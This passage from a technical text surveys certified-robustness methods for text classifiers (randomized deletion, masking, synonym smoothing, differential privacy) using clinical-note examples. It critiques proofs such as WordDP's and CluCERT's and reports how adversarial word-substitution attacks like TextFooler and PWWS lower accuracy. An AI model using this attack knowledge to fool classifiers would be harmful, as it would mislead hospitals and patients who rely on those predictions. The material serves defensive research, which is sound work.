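A 200-word note has 2²⁰⁰ possible sets of surviving words, too many to compute p exactly. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) estimates p with two separate samples. The first is used to find the most frequent class, and the second to compute a lower confidence bound on that class's probability. This bound replaces p in the certificate. If the bound is below one half, the system returns no prediction.

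If 98 of 100 variants receive the same class, the 95 percent lower bound is 0.938, which certifies only five substitutions at d = 0.9. If 3,920 of 4,000 variants agree, which is also 98 percent, the bound rises to 0.976 and certifies six substitutions.

At this confidence level, sampling error can make a certificate too large up to 5 percent of the time. The certificate also applies to the exact smoothed classifier, but a hospital would have to use a sampled version. In the example with p = 0.98, six substitutions could lower the top probability to 0.511. A vote over 1,000 variants would then pick the wrong class almost a quarter of the time, unless the system declined to answer when votes were close.

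### SAFER and the overlap between synonym sets

Randomly deleting words gives the same protection whether an attacker replaces "pain" with "ache" or with "fracture". If the attacker can use only listed synonyms, milder noise is enough. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) replaces every word with a random choice from a set of up to 100 related words, which can include the word itself. Synonyms have overlapping sets, so random replacement can turn the original note and the altered one into many of the same texts.

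Let P_w be the random set for word w. Among the synonyms that the attacker may use for w, let w′ be the one whose set overlaps least with P_w. The overlap is

q_w = |P_w ∩ P_w′| / |P_w|

and it plays the part that d played for deletion. If the attacker can change R words, let Q be the product of the R lowest overlaps in the note. No class probability can then shift by more than 1 − Q, and the prediction is safe if

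p_top − p_second > 2(1 − Q)

For a note with three replaceable words and overlaps of 0.90, 0.95 and 1, Q is 0.855. The gap must be more than 0.29, so with two classes the top probability must be above 0.645.

Ye and colleagues let the attacker change every word in a text. If each of 200 words had an overlap of 0.99, Q would be only 0.13 and the certificate would fail. The method can still work because many overlaps are exactly 1. SAFER links synonyms, their synonyms and so on into groups, and all the words in a group of 100 or fewer share the same random set, so swapping one for another doesn't change the distribution of variants. The Synonym Encoding Method achieves something similar by giving all the words in a group the same code, but SAFER still gives the model different words from the group.

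On film reviews from IMDB, a convolutional network with SAFER had a certified accuracy of 81.2 percent. The two interval methods from the previous section scored 79.7 and 78.7 percent on the same test. With BERT, SAFER reached 87.4 percent. An ordinary BERT classified 91 percent of clean reviews correctly, but only 20.1 percent when TextFooler attacked it.

The results for Amazon reviews, which have five possible ratings, were much weaker. SAFER had a certified accuracy of 24.9 percent, compared with 14.0 percent for the better interval method. If the five ratings were equally common, a model that always gave the same rating would have a certified accuracy of 20 percent.

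The size of the random sets determines how much noise the model has to tolerate. For the convolutional network on IMDB, accuracy in percent was:

| Largest size of a random set | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5 | 65.6 |
| 50 | 88.5 | 77.3 |
| 100 | 88.1 | 81.2 |
| 250 | 84.8 | 80.0 |
| 1,000 | 67.5 | 65.1 |

Small sets overlap too little for a strong certificate, while very large ones replace words with others that are only distantly related.

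Ye and colleagues used 5,000 variants per text and allowed a 1 percent chance of error. With two classes, their sampling correction adds 0.046 to the gap needed to certify a text. The guarantee also depends on knowing the attacker's synonym table. WordDP, covered in the next section, depends on synonym sets too.

### Masking words without a synonym list

RanMASK, which Zeng, Xu and colleagues introduced in 2021, needs no synonym table. It replaces a fixed share of the words with a blank marker. A hidden word cannot affect the answer, whatever the attacker wrote there. If a text has n words and s stay visible, the probability that all r altered words are hidden is

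C(n − r, s) / C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. For a 100-word text with 10 visible words and four alterations, it is 0.65, close to the 0.9⁴ = 0.66 for random deletion.

*MaskPure* (2024) gives these results for RanMASK on news topics. The last column shows the largest number of changed words at which more than half of the texts still have a correct, certified label:

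| Share of words masked | Accuracy (%) | Median certified changes |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2 | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7 | 2 |
| 80% | 92.0 | 3 |
| 90% | 91.1 | 5 |

This method suits news topic classification because many of the words in an article indicate its topic. Accuracy falls by only 5 points when the share of masked words rises from 40 to 90 percent.

Such certificates rely on an approximation that can make them invalid. Let Δ be the probability that at least one targeted word is visible, and let β be the probability that the base classifier gives the original class when this happens. An attack can lower the class's probability by at most βΔ. Setting β = 1 is always safe, but *MaskPure*, following RanMASK, uses the class's overall probability p instead. This assumes that seeing the targeted words does not affect the classifier's answer.

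An attacker would choose words that affect the prediction. Suppose a model sees 10 words from a 100-word note. It is right whenever at least one of four informative words is visible, and right 69 percent of the time otherwise. Its overall probability of the correct class is 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.69 = 0.80. The approximation certifies four changes, because 0.80 × 0.65 = 0.52, which is above 0.5. But if the attacker replaces the four informative words with ones that always mislead the model when visible, the probability falls to 0.65 × 0.69 = 0.45 and the prediction changes. The safe calculation, with β = 1, certifies only three changes. Clinical notes in which a few words contain most of the evidence are most exposed to this error.

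### Reordering, insertion and deletion

In *Text-CRS*, Zhang and colleagues cover synonym substitution, reordering, insertion and deletion. They describe each operation as a change in word order combined with a change in the word vectors. Deleting a word, for example, is treated as turning it into padding and moving it to the end. Text-CRS has a smoothing method for each operation, and one of these methods can be used for all four.

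Text-CRS certificates limit how far the word vectors can move, so even a single inserted word is covered only if its vector is close enough to that of the padding it replaces. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) states that such certificates typically fail to cover even one arbitrary edit. Certified accuracy for Text-CRS therefore measures something different from certified accuracy based on the number of edited words.

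RS-Del proves robustness to a limited number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions, although its only noise is random deletion. The proof uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the original and altered notes. If an attacker changes "reports chronic back pain" to "reports severe chronic pain", the shared sequence is "reports chronic pain". Random deletion can reduce both notes to that sequence or parts of it.

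Let a be the number of words in the original that lie outside the shared sequence, and b the number in the altered note. All the extra words disappear with probability d^a from the original and d^b from the altered note. In those cases, the fragments of both notes follow the same distribution. At least p − (1 − d^a) of the original's probability for its class must come from these shared fragments. Rescaling it for the altered note gives

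p_c(x′) ≥ d^(b − a) · (p − 1 + d^a)

A substitution adds one to both a and b. An insertion adds one to b, and a deletion adds one to a. With d = 0.9 and p = 0.98, the certificates for two classes are:

| Attacker's edits | Lowest probability after r edits | Edits covered |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutions only | p − 1 + d^r | 6 |
| Insertions only | p · d^r | 6 |
| Deletions only | 1 − (1 − p)/d^r | 30 |
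| Any mixture | p − 1 + d^r | 6 |

The certificate covers many more deletions because most random variants of the original already lack the words that the attacker would remove.

Huang, Marchant and colleagues tested RS-Del on malware detection, where the sequence consists of a program's bytes. The last column adds the ceiling implied by the formula:

| Deletion rate | Clean accuracy (%) | Median certified edits (bytes) | Ceiling |
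|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 98.9 | – | – |
| 90% | 97.1 | 6 | 6 |
| 99% | 98.1 | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5 | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 83.7 | 688 | 692 |

The medians are close to the ceilings, so the deletion rate limited these certificates more than the detector's uncertainty did. But 137 bytes were typically about 0.06 percent of a file. Deleting 99.5 percent of a file that size still leaves over a thousand bytes, whereas a 200-word note would have one word left on average.

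RS-Del can also give one class more protection than the other. Suppose a claims checker flags a note whenever at least 10 percent of its variants look suspicious, instead of at least half. With d = 0.9 and 98 percent of variants suspicious, the certificate for the flag grows from 6 edits to 20. This would suit insurance claims, since a dishonest provider wants to avoid a flag and has little reason to cause one, though it would also flag more honest claims. On malware, changing the threshold raised the median certificate for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes without lowering accuracy.

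### Deleting more from longer texts

CERT-ED (2024), by the group behind RS-Del, applies random deletion to text with the same rate for every input. This wastes some of the potential of long texts, which can lose a larger share of their words and still be easy to classify. AdaptDel sets the rate for a text of n words to

max(d₀, 1 − k/n)

where d₀ is a minimum rate and k is roughly the number of words to keep. In the test on film reviews, d₀ was 0.9 and k was 23. A 500-word review therefore loses 95.4 percent of its words, leaving 23 instead of 50. A 100-word review stays at the minimum rate and keeps 10.

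The proof is harder than for a fixed deletion rate, because an attacker who adds or removes words also changes the rate. AdaptDel checks every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions that adds up to r. For each one, it assumes the base classifier is correct only on the fragments that lose the most probability at the new rate.

A second version, AdaptDel+, sorts texts into groups by length and uses training data to choose how many words to keep in each group. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues tested both versions with RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. The first three columns of figures show clean accuracy in percent, and the others show the average number of word edits covered, counting misclassified texts as zero:

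| Texts | No smoothing | CERT-ED | AdaptDel+ | CERT-ED, edits | AdaptDel, edits | AdaptDel+, edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews (five ratings) | 69.3 | 58.6 | 56.2 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 93.5 | 88.3 | 88.1 | 2.35 | 2.86 | 2.77 |
| Email (spam or not) | 98.0 | 97.8 | 96.9 | 5.03 | 6.25 | 12.35 |
| News (reliable or not) | 99.2 | 98.2 | 95.1 | 4.94 | 5.65 | 10.69 |

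The paper's main result is that the median number of altered texts a certificate covers increased by up to 30 orders of magnitude. Each extra word edit multiplies the number of possible texts by roughly a million, so this is equivalent to about five more edits. AdaptDel+ raised the average number of word edits covered from 5.0 to 12.4 for email and from 4.9 to 10.7 for news. It gained almost nothing on Yelp, and on IMDB its median certified region was slightly smaller than CERT-ED's.

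The news items averaged 270 words, so 10.7 edits is about 4 percent of the text. That matches the smallest limit in the attacks on ClinicalBERT.

Larger certificates did not improve accuracy under attack. On 200 film reviews, TextFooler reduced accuracy from 88.0 to 53.0 percent with CERT-ED and from 86.0 to 48.5 percent with AdaptDel. Both did far better than an adversarially trained model, whose accuracy fell from 94.0 to 10.0 percent. A certificate for two or three words offers little protection against an attack that can change many more.

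### Certificates for large language models

Smoothing needs only the model's answers, so in principle it works on a large language model that the defender can reach only through a paid service. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, applied it to GPT-3.5. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model ranks the words in a text by importance and keeps a fixed number of them.
2. The method masks random positions and fills them with synonyms of the masked words.
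3. It turns each variant into a vector, groups similar variants, and keeps the largest group.
4. GPT-3.5 labels the variants in that group, and the most frequent label is the prediction.
5. The method calculates how many word changes the prediction can withstand.

Wang and colleagues compared it with RanMASK and with SelfDenoise, which asks a language model to fill in the masked words. They used 1,000 variants per text. The average numbers of certified word changes were:

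| Method | Short film reviews | News topics | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without grouping | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

CluCERT's improvements are modest, and several steps appear to invalidate the proof.

The proof requires the original and altered texts to produce the same variant whenever the altered words are masked. This holds if the replacements depend only on the words still visible, but CluCERT draws them from synonyms of the masked word. If an attacker changes "denies" to "reports", the masked word could be replaced with "rejects" in the original text and "describes" in the altered one, so the attacker's change still affects the model's input. A valid proof must account for the overlap between the two sets of synonyms, as SAFER does.

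The bound also includes a factor γ, the worst-case probability that the model's answers differ when an altered word stays visible. For a deterministic model, γ is 1 if any such pair of texts produces different answers. Wang and colleagues instead set γ to the top class's overall probability, the same approximation that can fail in RanMASK.

Grouping the variants causes a further problem, because a bound on how far an attacker can move a label's underlying probability doesn't limit the change after grouping. Suppose 510 of 1,000 variants form one group, all labeled "high risk", and the other 490 form a second group, all labeled "low risk". Keeping only the largest group makes the support for "high risk" appear to be 100 percent. If the attacker's change moves 20 variants to the second group, that group becomes the largest and the support for "high risk" falls to zero, even though the underlying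 probability has moved by only 2 percentage points.

The theorem about grouping assumes that grouping raises the probability of the top class and concludes that the certificate grows, but it doesn't show that the larger certificate is valid. The confidence bound also assumes independent samples, while CluCERT keeps or discards each variant depending on all the others. A filter that applied a fixed rule to each variant separately would be compatible with the proof if the discarded variants still counted toward the total, because the filter would then count as part of the base classifier.

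Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the certified number of changes applies to the shortened text. An attacker edits the full note, and changing one word there could lead the language model to select several different words. One edit to the note might then count as several edits to the shortened text.

The results under attack come from a different model, Vicuna, so these problems don't affect them. DeepWordBug succeeded on 31.2 percent of short film reviews with CluCERT and 47.4 percent with RanMASK, which supports CluCERT as an empirical defence.

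Even a valid certificate of this kind would cover only a label or a final number, like the one the model returned in the mathematics test, because the proof depends on how often the same answer appears. A model that writes summaries could give 1,000 different answers to 1,000 variants, so there would be no majority answer to certify. A separate classifier could sort the summaries into "recommends surgery" and "does not", and smoothing could then certify that label. But the drug doses in the summary could still change while the label stayed the same.

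### Model calls, short notes and negation

Smoothing takes a lot of computation because every prediction requires many model calls. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues used 1,000 variants to choose a label and another 4,000 to certify it. For a film review on one high-end graphics processor, this took 13.3 seconds with RanMASK, 3.3 with CERT-ED and 1.8 with AdaptDel+. Deletion is faster than masking because it shortens the input. At 3.3 seconds each, certifying 50,000 texts, about one for each admission in MIMIC-III, would take 46 hours. Screening 1,000 notes a day through a paid language model, with 1,000 variants each, would mean paying for a million calls daily.

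Deletion could make long discharge summaries easier to handle. ClinicalBERT has to split them, but deleting 90 percent of a 2,000-word summary would leave about 200 words, which would usually fit in a single pass.

Noise reduces accuracy most when the answer depends on details. With CERT-ED, accuracy fell by less than one point on email, but by more than 10 points on Yelp reviews, where the model has to distinguish five ratings. Raising AdaptDel's minimum deletion rate from 90 to 95 percent increased the average certificate on Yelp from 0.99 to 1.41 words, but lowered accuracy from 57.0 to 48.4 percent.

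Short notes are even harder to certify. If a note has ten words and the deletion rate is 0.9, nothing remains in 35 percent of the variants. The base classifier must give all these empty variants the same label. Any other label can have a probability of at most 0.65, so a certificate for that label covers at most one substitution. Many triage notes and radiology conclusions are not much longer than ten words.

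Deleting "no" from "no pulmonary embolism" reverses the meaning, yet a certificate that covers one deletion requires the same label for both notes. The same conflict arises with "hypertension" and "hypotension", and Huang, Marchant and colleagues illustrate it for substitution with "He likes cat" and "He hates cat". More samples cannot resolve it. SAFER avoids it if its synonym sets are correct, but doesn't cover attacks that delete "no".

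The noise can also reverse the meaning. At a deletion rate of 0.9, nine in ten variants of "no pulmonary embolism" that keep "pulmonary embolism" lose the "no". A smoothed model may therefore have difficulty distinguishing a diagnosis that a doctor ruled out from one that the patient has. RS-Del can delete larger units than single words, so a hospital could treat "no pulmonary embolism" as one unit, and random deletion would never remove the "no" alone. But a certificate for one edited unit would still cover replacing the whole phrase with "pulmonary embolism", so the model would have to give both versions the same label.

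## Proving robustness with differential privacy

Certificates based on random deletion or replacement compare the variants that two notes can produce. Differential privacy, which computer scientists developed to protect people whose records are in a database, leads to a similar guarantee by limiting how much the output of a random procedure can depend on any one part of the input. If changing one word barely changes the distribution of a classifier's outputs, an attacker who changes that word cannot move the average output far enough to reverse a confident prediction.

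WordDP applies this idea to synonym substitution. Its published proof does not hold in general, because a permitted substitution can change the prediction for a note that passes the certification test.

### From private outputs to stable predictions

A random procedure A satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for any two neighbouring databases D and D′ and any set of outputs S,

P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) ∈ S)

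Neighbouring databases usually differ in one person's record. Changing that record can increase the probability of any result by at most 11 percent when ε = 0.1, and by at most a factor of 4.5 when ε = 1.5.

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records. In their method, PixelDP, the random procedure is a classifier that includes added noise and gives each class a score between 0 and 1. PixelDP predicts the class with the highest average score over the noise.

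The privacy bound on probabilities also applies to the average of a score between 0 and 1. This average equals the area under the curve P(score > t) as t runs from 0 to 1. Each probability on the curve can grow by a factor of at most e^ε, so the average can grow by at most the same factor.

Let s_c(x) be the average score of the top class c on the clean input x, and s_i(x) the average score of any other class i. For every permitted altered input x′,

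s_c(x′) ≥ s_c(x) / e^ε

s_i(x′) ≤ e^ε · s_i(x)

The top class therefore stays ahead if s_c(x)/e^ε is greater than e^ε · s_i(x), which means that

s_c(x) > e^(2ε) · s_i(x)

for every other class. One factor of e^ε covers the most the top class can lose, and the other covers the most a rival can gain.

With two classes, the scores add up to 1, so the condition becomes a minimum score for the top class. It is somewhat stricter than necessary. At ε = 0.5, scores of 0.70 and 0.30 fail, because the top class could fall to 0.42 and the rival could rise to 0.49. But these cannot both happen, since the two scores must still add up to 1. If the rival has at most 0.49, the top class has at least 0.51. Using this fact lowers the minimum:

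| ε | e^(2ε) | Minimum top score, general condition | Minimum for two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 1.0 | 7.4 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| 1.5 | 20.1 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

A small ε makes certification easier but usually requires more noise, which lowers accuracy.

### Noise in PixelDP

PixelDP can add Laplace noise, a bell-like distribution with a sharp peak, to the image or to the output of an early layer. Its standard deviation is

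σ = √2 · Δ · L / ε

where L is the largest change the attacker can make and Δ is the most that the layers before the noise can magnify it. For noise added directly to the image, an L1 limit of 0.1 and ε = 0.5 give a standard deviation of 0.28 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the same noise, an attack twice as large doubles ε to 1.0, and the minimum top score in the general condition rises from 0.73 to 0.88.

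Any computation on the output of a differentially private procedure preserves the guarantee, so the layers after the noise can be arbitrarily deep and complex. Interval bounds, by contrast, become looser with each layer. This property allowed Lecuyer and colleagues to put the noise in a separate autoencoder in front of an existing network. MagNet's reformer also sits in front of the network, but it has no proof of robustness.

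They applied this to a large network for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The network had a certified accuracy of 60 percent against L2 changes of up to 0.1, and the noise lowered its clean accuracy from 77.5 to 69 percent. They had to train with noise, because adding it only at prediction time left almost no certified accuracy.

Nobody can calculate the average scores of such a network exactly, so PixelDP estimates them from n noisy runs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of a sample average, gives a margin of

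t = √( ln(2C / (1 − η)) / 2n )

for C classes and a confidence level η. The condition must then hold with t subtracted from the top score and added to the others. For two classes, 1,000 runs and 95 percent confidence, t is 0.047, which raises the minimum top score at ε = 0.5 from 0.73 to 0.78.

### The exponential mechanism

Adding noise to a word's vector usually produces a vector that matches no word. Wang and colleagues therefore based WordDP on the exponential mechanism, a standard private method for choosing from a list. It selects an option r with a probability proportional to

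exp( ε · u(D, r) / 2Δu )

where the utility u(D, r) measures how good r is for database D, and the sensitivity Δu is the most that any option's utility can differ between neighbouring databases.

Suppose a hospital wants to announce its more common diagnosis without revealing much about any patient. Twelve patients have pneumonia and ten have heart failure. The utility of a diagnosis is the number of patients who have it, so the sensitivity is 1. At ε = 0.5, the mechanism announces pneumonia with probability 0.62. If one patient's diagnosis changes from pneumonia to heart failure, the counts are equal and the probability becomes 0.50. The announcement reveals little about that patient, because either result was possible with either diagnosis.

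The formula contains a 2 because changing a record can affect both an option's own weight and the total weight by which the mechanism divides. Each effect can change the option's probability by a factor of up to e^(ε/2).

### How WordDP classifies a text

WordDP treats the sentence as the database and each word as a record. The options are the versions of the submitted text X with at most L words replaced by synonyms. The utility of a version X′ is

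u(X′) = exp( −‖f(X′) − f(X)‖₁ )

where f gives the classifier's probabilities for all classes. A version that the classifier scores like the submitted text has a utility near 1, and one with very different scores has a lower utility. Wang and colleagues give the sensitivity as 1 − 1/e, or 0.632.

The exact mechanism needs a score for every version. A note with 50 replaceable words, four synonyms each and a limit of five changes has about 2.2 billion versions. WordDP instead samples n of them with equal probability and corrects for this with weights:

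1. It classifies the submitted text and the n sampled versions.
2. It gives each version the weight exp(ε · u / 2Δu).
3. It multiplies each version's scores by its weight and combines the results for each class.
4. It predicts the class with the highest total.
5. It certifies the prediction if the top class passes the e^(2ε) test after allowing for sampling error.

The weights have a modest effect on the average. For example, if a submitted note has a risk score of 0.80 and two variants have scores of 0.70 and 0.30, their weights at ε = 1 are 2.21, 1.91 and 1.34. The weighted average is 0.64, compared with 0.60 if all three count equally.

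Most sampled versions also contain close to the maximum number of changes. In the 50-word example, 97 percent have exactly five. When L is large, WordDP therefore rarely samples a text close to its input. Wang and colleagues found that this helped more with altered texts than with clean ones.

### A certified note that one substitution changes

The following analysis of the proof is my own. The exponential mechanism requires the list of options to be the same for both databases, but WordDP's list changes with the submitted text.

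Take the note "reports severe pain", in which each word has one synonym: "states", "intense" and "ache". The attacker can change one word, so L = 1. With invented risk scores and ε = 0.5, the weights are:

| Version | Risk score | Weight if the original is submitted | Weight if "reports severe ache" is submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| reports severe pain | 1.0 | 1.49 | 1.19 |
| reports severe ache | 0.6 | 1.19 | 1.49 |
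| reports intense pain | 1.0 | 1.49 | – |
| states severe pain | 1.0 | 1.49 | – |
| reports intense ache | 0.0 | – | 1.13 |
| states severe ache | 0.0 | – | 1.13 |
| Weighted average | | 0.92 | 0.42 |

The original note has an average of 0.92, above the 0.73 needed, so WordDP certifies it as high risk. But the permitted change of "pain" to "ache" lowers the average to 0.42, and the prediction becomes low risk. These averages are exact, so taking more samples would not prevent this failure.

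The privacy claim fails for the same reason. "Reports intense ache" has a probability of zero when the original note is submitted and 0.23 when the altered one is, so no value of ε can bound the ratio of the two probabilities.

The overlap is even smaller for longer texts. A note with 100 replaceable words and four synonyms for each has 401 versions with at most one change. If an attacker replaces one word, the altered note also has 401 such versions, but only five of them are among the original 401, and the classifier's scores on the other 396 had no influence on the certificate.

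WordDP can't avoid this problem by always using the list around the clean text, because a defender who receives an altered note doesn't know what the clean one was.

The two lists match when L is at least the number of replaceable words and all the words in a synonym group have the same synonyms. Wang and colleagues assume the second condition. Lists of nearest neighbours in a vector space usually don't meet it, because they only partly overlap. The experiments used limits from 5 to 40 words. A short news item might have no more than 40 replaceable words, but a film review usually has more.

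### The range of the utility

The second error is that Wang and colleagues put the L1 distance between two sets of probabilities between 0 and 1, when it can reach 2. If one version has probabilities of 1 and 0 and the other has 0 and 1, the distance is |1 − 0| + |0 − 1| = 2. The utility can therefore fall to e^(−2), or 0.135, and the sensitivity is 0.865 instead of 0.632. Wang repeats the mistake in the dissertation, where the proof is much the same.

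If the formula uses the smaller value, the mechanism's privacy parameter can reach 1.37ε. Dividing the L1 distance by two, or using the correct sensitivity, would fix this.

The certification test survives the mistake if the lists match. Submitting a different version changes the weight of each option by a factor of at most

exp( ε · 0.865 / (2 × 0.632) ) = e^(0.68ε)

The top class's total can therefore fall, and a rival's rise, by at most that factor. The exact mechanism divides every class's total by the same total weight, so the division doesn't affect which class wins. A lead of e^(1.37ε) is enough, while WordDP requires e^(2ε).

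The same argument repairs a step in the proof for uniform sampling, where Wang and colleagues use one total weight for both texts even though the total depends on which text is submitted. They also conclude that the altered text keeps a lead of e^(2ε), but their preceding steps show only that the top class stays ahead, which is all a certificate needs.

### Sampling error with weights above one

The third problem is the margin for sampling error. The form of Hoeffding's inequality used for PixelDP applies to values between 0 and 1. But WordDP multiplies the classifier's scores by weights that are all greater than 1, because the exponent is always positive. The largest possible weight is exp(ε / 1.264), and the margin t has to grow by the same factor.

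The next table shows how this affects the minimum top score with two classes, 1,000 samples and 95 percent confidence. The scores are shares of the total weight, and the calculation assumes that nearly all variants receive the largest weight. It also treats the combined scores as averages, as the proof does, although the printed formula sums them without dividing by n.

| ε | Largest weight | No sampling error | WordDP's margin | Corrected margin |
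|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.49 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| 1.0 | 2.21 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 1.5 | 3.28 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.999 |

The correction matters little at ε = 0.5, but at ε = 1.5 it would prevent almost all predictions from passing unless the defender took many more samples. Restoring the original margin would take about 11 times as many.

### What remains of the guarantee

WordDP gives a valid certificate if every replaceable word may change, all synonyms in a group share one list, and the defender corrects the sampling margin. Because that certificate covers any number of substitutions, a defender who wants protection against only five could still use it.

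In that case, the method works better without its weights. If every version counts equally, all versions of a note have the same list and average, which corresponds to ε = 0. The top class then only needs to beat the runner-up by enough to rule out sampling error. With two classes and 1,000 samples, a score of 0.55 would be enough, compared with 0.78 at ε = 0.5. SAFER, which replaces words at random, already achieves this for words whose random sets overlap completely.

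The weights keep the prediction closer to the submitted text. This can help when a synonym list wrongly includes opposites, because equal averaging gives the same answer for both words. But the more the prediction depends on the doctor's words, the more an attacker can gain by changing them.

There appears to be no published correction or reply on these points. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) repeats the guarantee without testing it. In the Text-CRS paper, Zhang and colleagues object that WordDP covers only substitutions and treats all synonyms as equally likely, which they blame for its low certified accuracy. These objections concern how useful WordDP is and don't address its proof.

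Similar errors have been found elsewhere. *A Neighbourhood-Aware Differential Privacy Mechanism for Static Word Embeddings* (2023) reports that Habernal showed in 2021 that AdePT, a system for rewriting text privately, lacked the privacy its developers claimed. Habernal also proved a weaker guarantee for it.

Wang and colleagues' claim to be the first to connect differential privacy and robustness for text is also doubtful. *Differentially Private Adversarial Robustness Through Randomized Perturbations* (2020) had already used a differentially private method to choose substitute words, randomly replacing words in copies of the training texts while keeping the labels. This is a form of training on altered examples, so WordDP may still have been the first attempt at a certificate.

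### Accuracy under attack

The main experiment used a single-layer LSTM on film reviews from IMDB and news articles from AG News. Its clean accuracy was 88.4 and 91.8 percent. Wang and colleagues attacked it with PWWS, the synonym attack that takes its replacements from WordNet, and reported these accuracies:

| Defence | IMDB | AG News | Texts counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.172 | 0.194 | All attacked texts |
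| Interval bounds | 0.722 | 0.823 | All attacked texts |
| Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble | 0.823 | 0.909 | All attacked texts |
| SAFER | 0.727 | 0.647 | Probably certified texts only |
| WordDP | 0.972 | 0.719 | Certified texts only, best setting |

The last row is not comparable with the second and third. Wang and colleagues report conditional accuracy, which is the share of texts the model classified correctly after the attack, counting only texts whose clean versions passed the certification test. The figures for interval bounds and the Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble come from those methods' own papers and include texts that were hard to defend.

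Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 reviews, 100 of which WordDP had certified. WordDP correctly classifies 97 of the certified reviews and 500 of the other 900. Its conditional accuracy, which counts only the certified reviews, is 0.97, but its accuracy over all the reviews is 0.60.

The best setting also likely certifies few texts, because raising ε increased conditional accuracy but reduced the share of texts certified. On IMDB, that share was close to zero at ε = 1.5. A stricter test leaves only the model's most confident predictions, which would be the hardest for an attacker to change under almost any defence.

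The choice of texts probably raised the figures further. Wang and colleagues describe WordDP's accuracy on clean texts as close to 100 percent, although the LSTM misclassifies 8 to 12 percent of clean texts. They most likely tested only texts that the LSTM had classified correctly. If so, 0.972 would correspond to about 0.86 over a normal test set on IMDB, and 0.719 to about 0.66 on AG News, even if WordDP had certified every text.

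The comparison with SAFER is fairer, since Wang and colleagues ran SAFER themselves on the altered texts. With limits of 20 and 40 words, they found settings at which WordDP certified more texts than SAFER and had a higher conditional accuracy. This is evidence that WordDP works as an empirical defence against PWWS, but it doesn't show more certified robustness, because WordDP's count includes certificates that the proof doesn't support.

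With WordDP's limit fixed at 40 words, accuracy surprisingly rose when the attacker could change more words. PWWS stops as soon as the prediction changes, so the texts that needed many changes were those the LSTM had classified confidently, and WordDP's averaging could easily restore those predictions. An attacker who kept changing words after the prediction changed, or who attacked WordDP itself, would be a harder test.

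### Why certified texts still failed

If a certificate is valid and covers the attack, the model must give the altered text the same label as the clean one. Since nearly all the clean texts had the right label, conditional accuracy should have been close to 1 at every setting. On AG News, it was at most 0.719, so the model misclassified at least 28 percent of the certified texts under attack.

Sampling error cannot account for that, because at a 95 percent confidence level it should affect at most about 5 percent of certificates. It could account for the 2.8 percent failure rate on IMDB.

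A more likely cause is that the attack used words outside the certified synonym sets. WordDP builds its sets from GloVe, a collection of word vectors, while PWWS uses WordNet. PWWS also replaces names of people, places and organisations with other names of the same type. Two words that share a WordNet entry can be far apart in GloVe, especially when one of them is rare or has several meanings. News articles contain many names, which may be why failures were much more common on AG News.

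Wang and colleagues tested only altered texts within the limit on the number of changes, but they did not report how many replacements came from outside the sets. A program could easily check this by looking up every replaced word in each certified text that failed. If all the replacements in a text came from inside the sets, the text is a counterexample to the certificate, like the three-word note above. Otherwise, the failure does not contradict the certificate, though the certificate did not protect against that attack.

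The gap between the lists of versions may also have caused failures. Its effect should be greatest when L is small compared with the length of the text.

### Speed, BERT and a version without certificates

WordDP took 6.25 seconds to classify and certify a film review and 3.21 seconds for a news article. SAFER took 230.35 and 96.68 seconds, or 37 and 30 times as long. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to SAFER's comparison of synonym sets. Since the overlap between two words' sets doesn't depend on the text, a program could calculate all the overlaps once and store them, which should remove most of the time spent on comparison. Any difference in the number of samples would also affect the times.

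The dissertation adds tests with BERT, in which accuracy under attack was again much higher with the defence than without it. Wang did not train BERT on altered texts for these tests, and reports that SAFER's certified accuracy was close to zero under the same conditions. SAFER did well with BERT in its developers' tests, so the lack of this training is a more likely cause of its low result than BERT itself.

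Wang also proposes a version that gives up certification and reverses the utility:

u(X′) = exp( α‖f(X′) − f(X)‖₁ )

Versions that the model scores differently from the submitted text now count more. The reasoning is that if the text has been altered, most versions near it are probably normal, so the differing scores are likely to be right. This resembles the reversed predictions in RADAR and MATCH, and has the same drawback on clean records.

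The experiments set ε to 10, which makes the weights extremely uneven. The dissertation gives the utility a range from 1 to e, which implies that α is 1. A version whose probabilities differ by an L1 distance of 1 would have 148 times the weight of one that agrees completely, and at a distance of 2 the ratio is about 120 million. A version of a clean note in which a single synonym reverses the model's answer could therefore outweigh every other version.

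### Protecting a prediction and protecting a patient

Hospitals more often encounter differential privacy as a way to protect the patients whose records train a model. In that setting, neighbouring databases are training sets that differ in one patient. Differential privacy guarantees that removing any one patient's record would barely change the trained model, so someone who studies the model can learn little about that patient.

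For WordDP, the databases are two versions of the model's input note. The guarantee would be that changing a word barely changes the prediction. Wang and colleagues state that they do not aim to protect the training data, and a model with WordDP could still reveal details memorised from patient notes. WordDP also doesn't hide the submitted note from the hospital's software.

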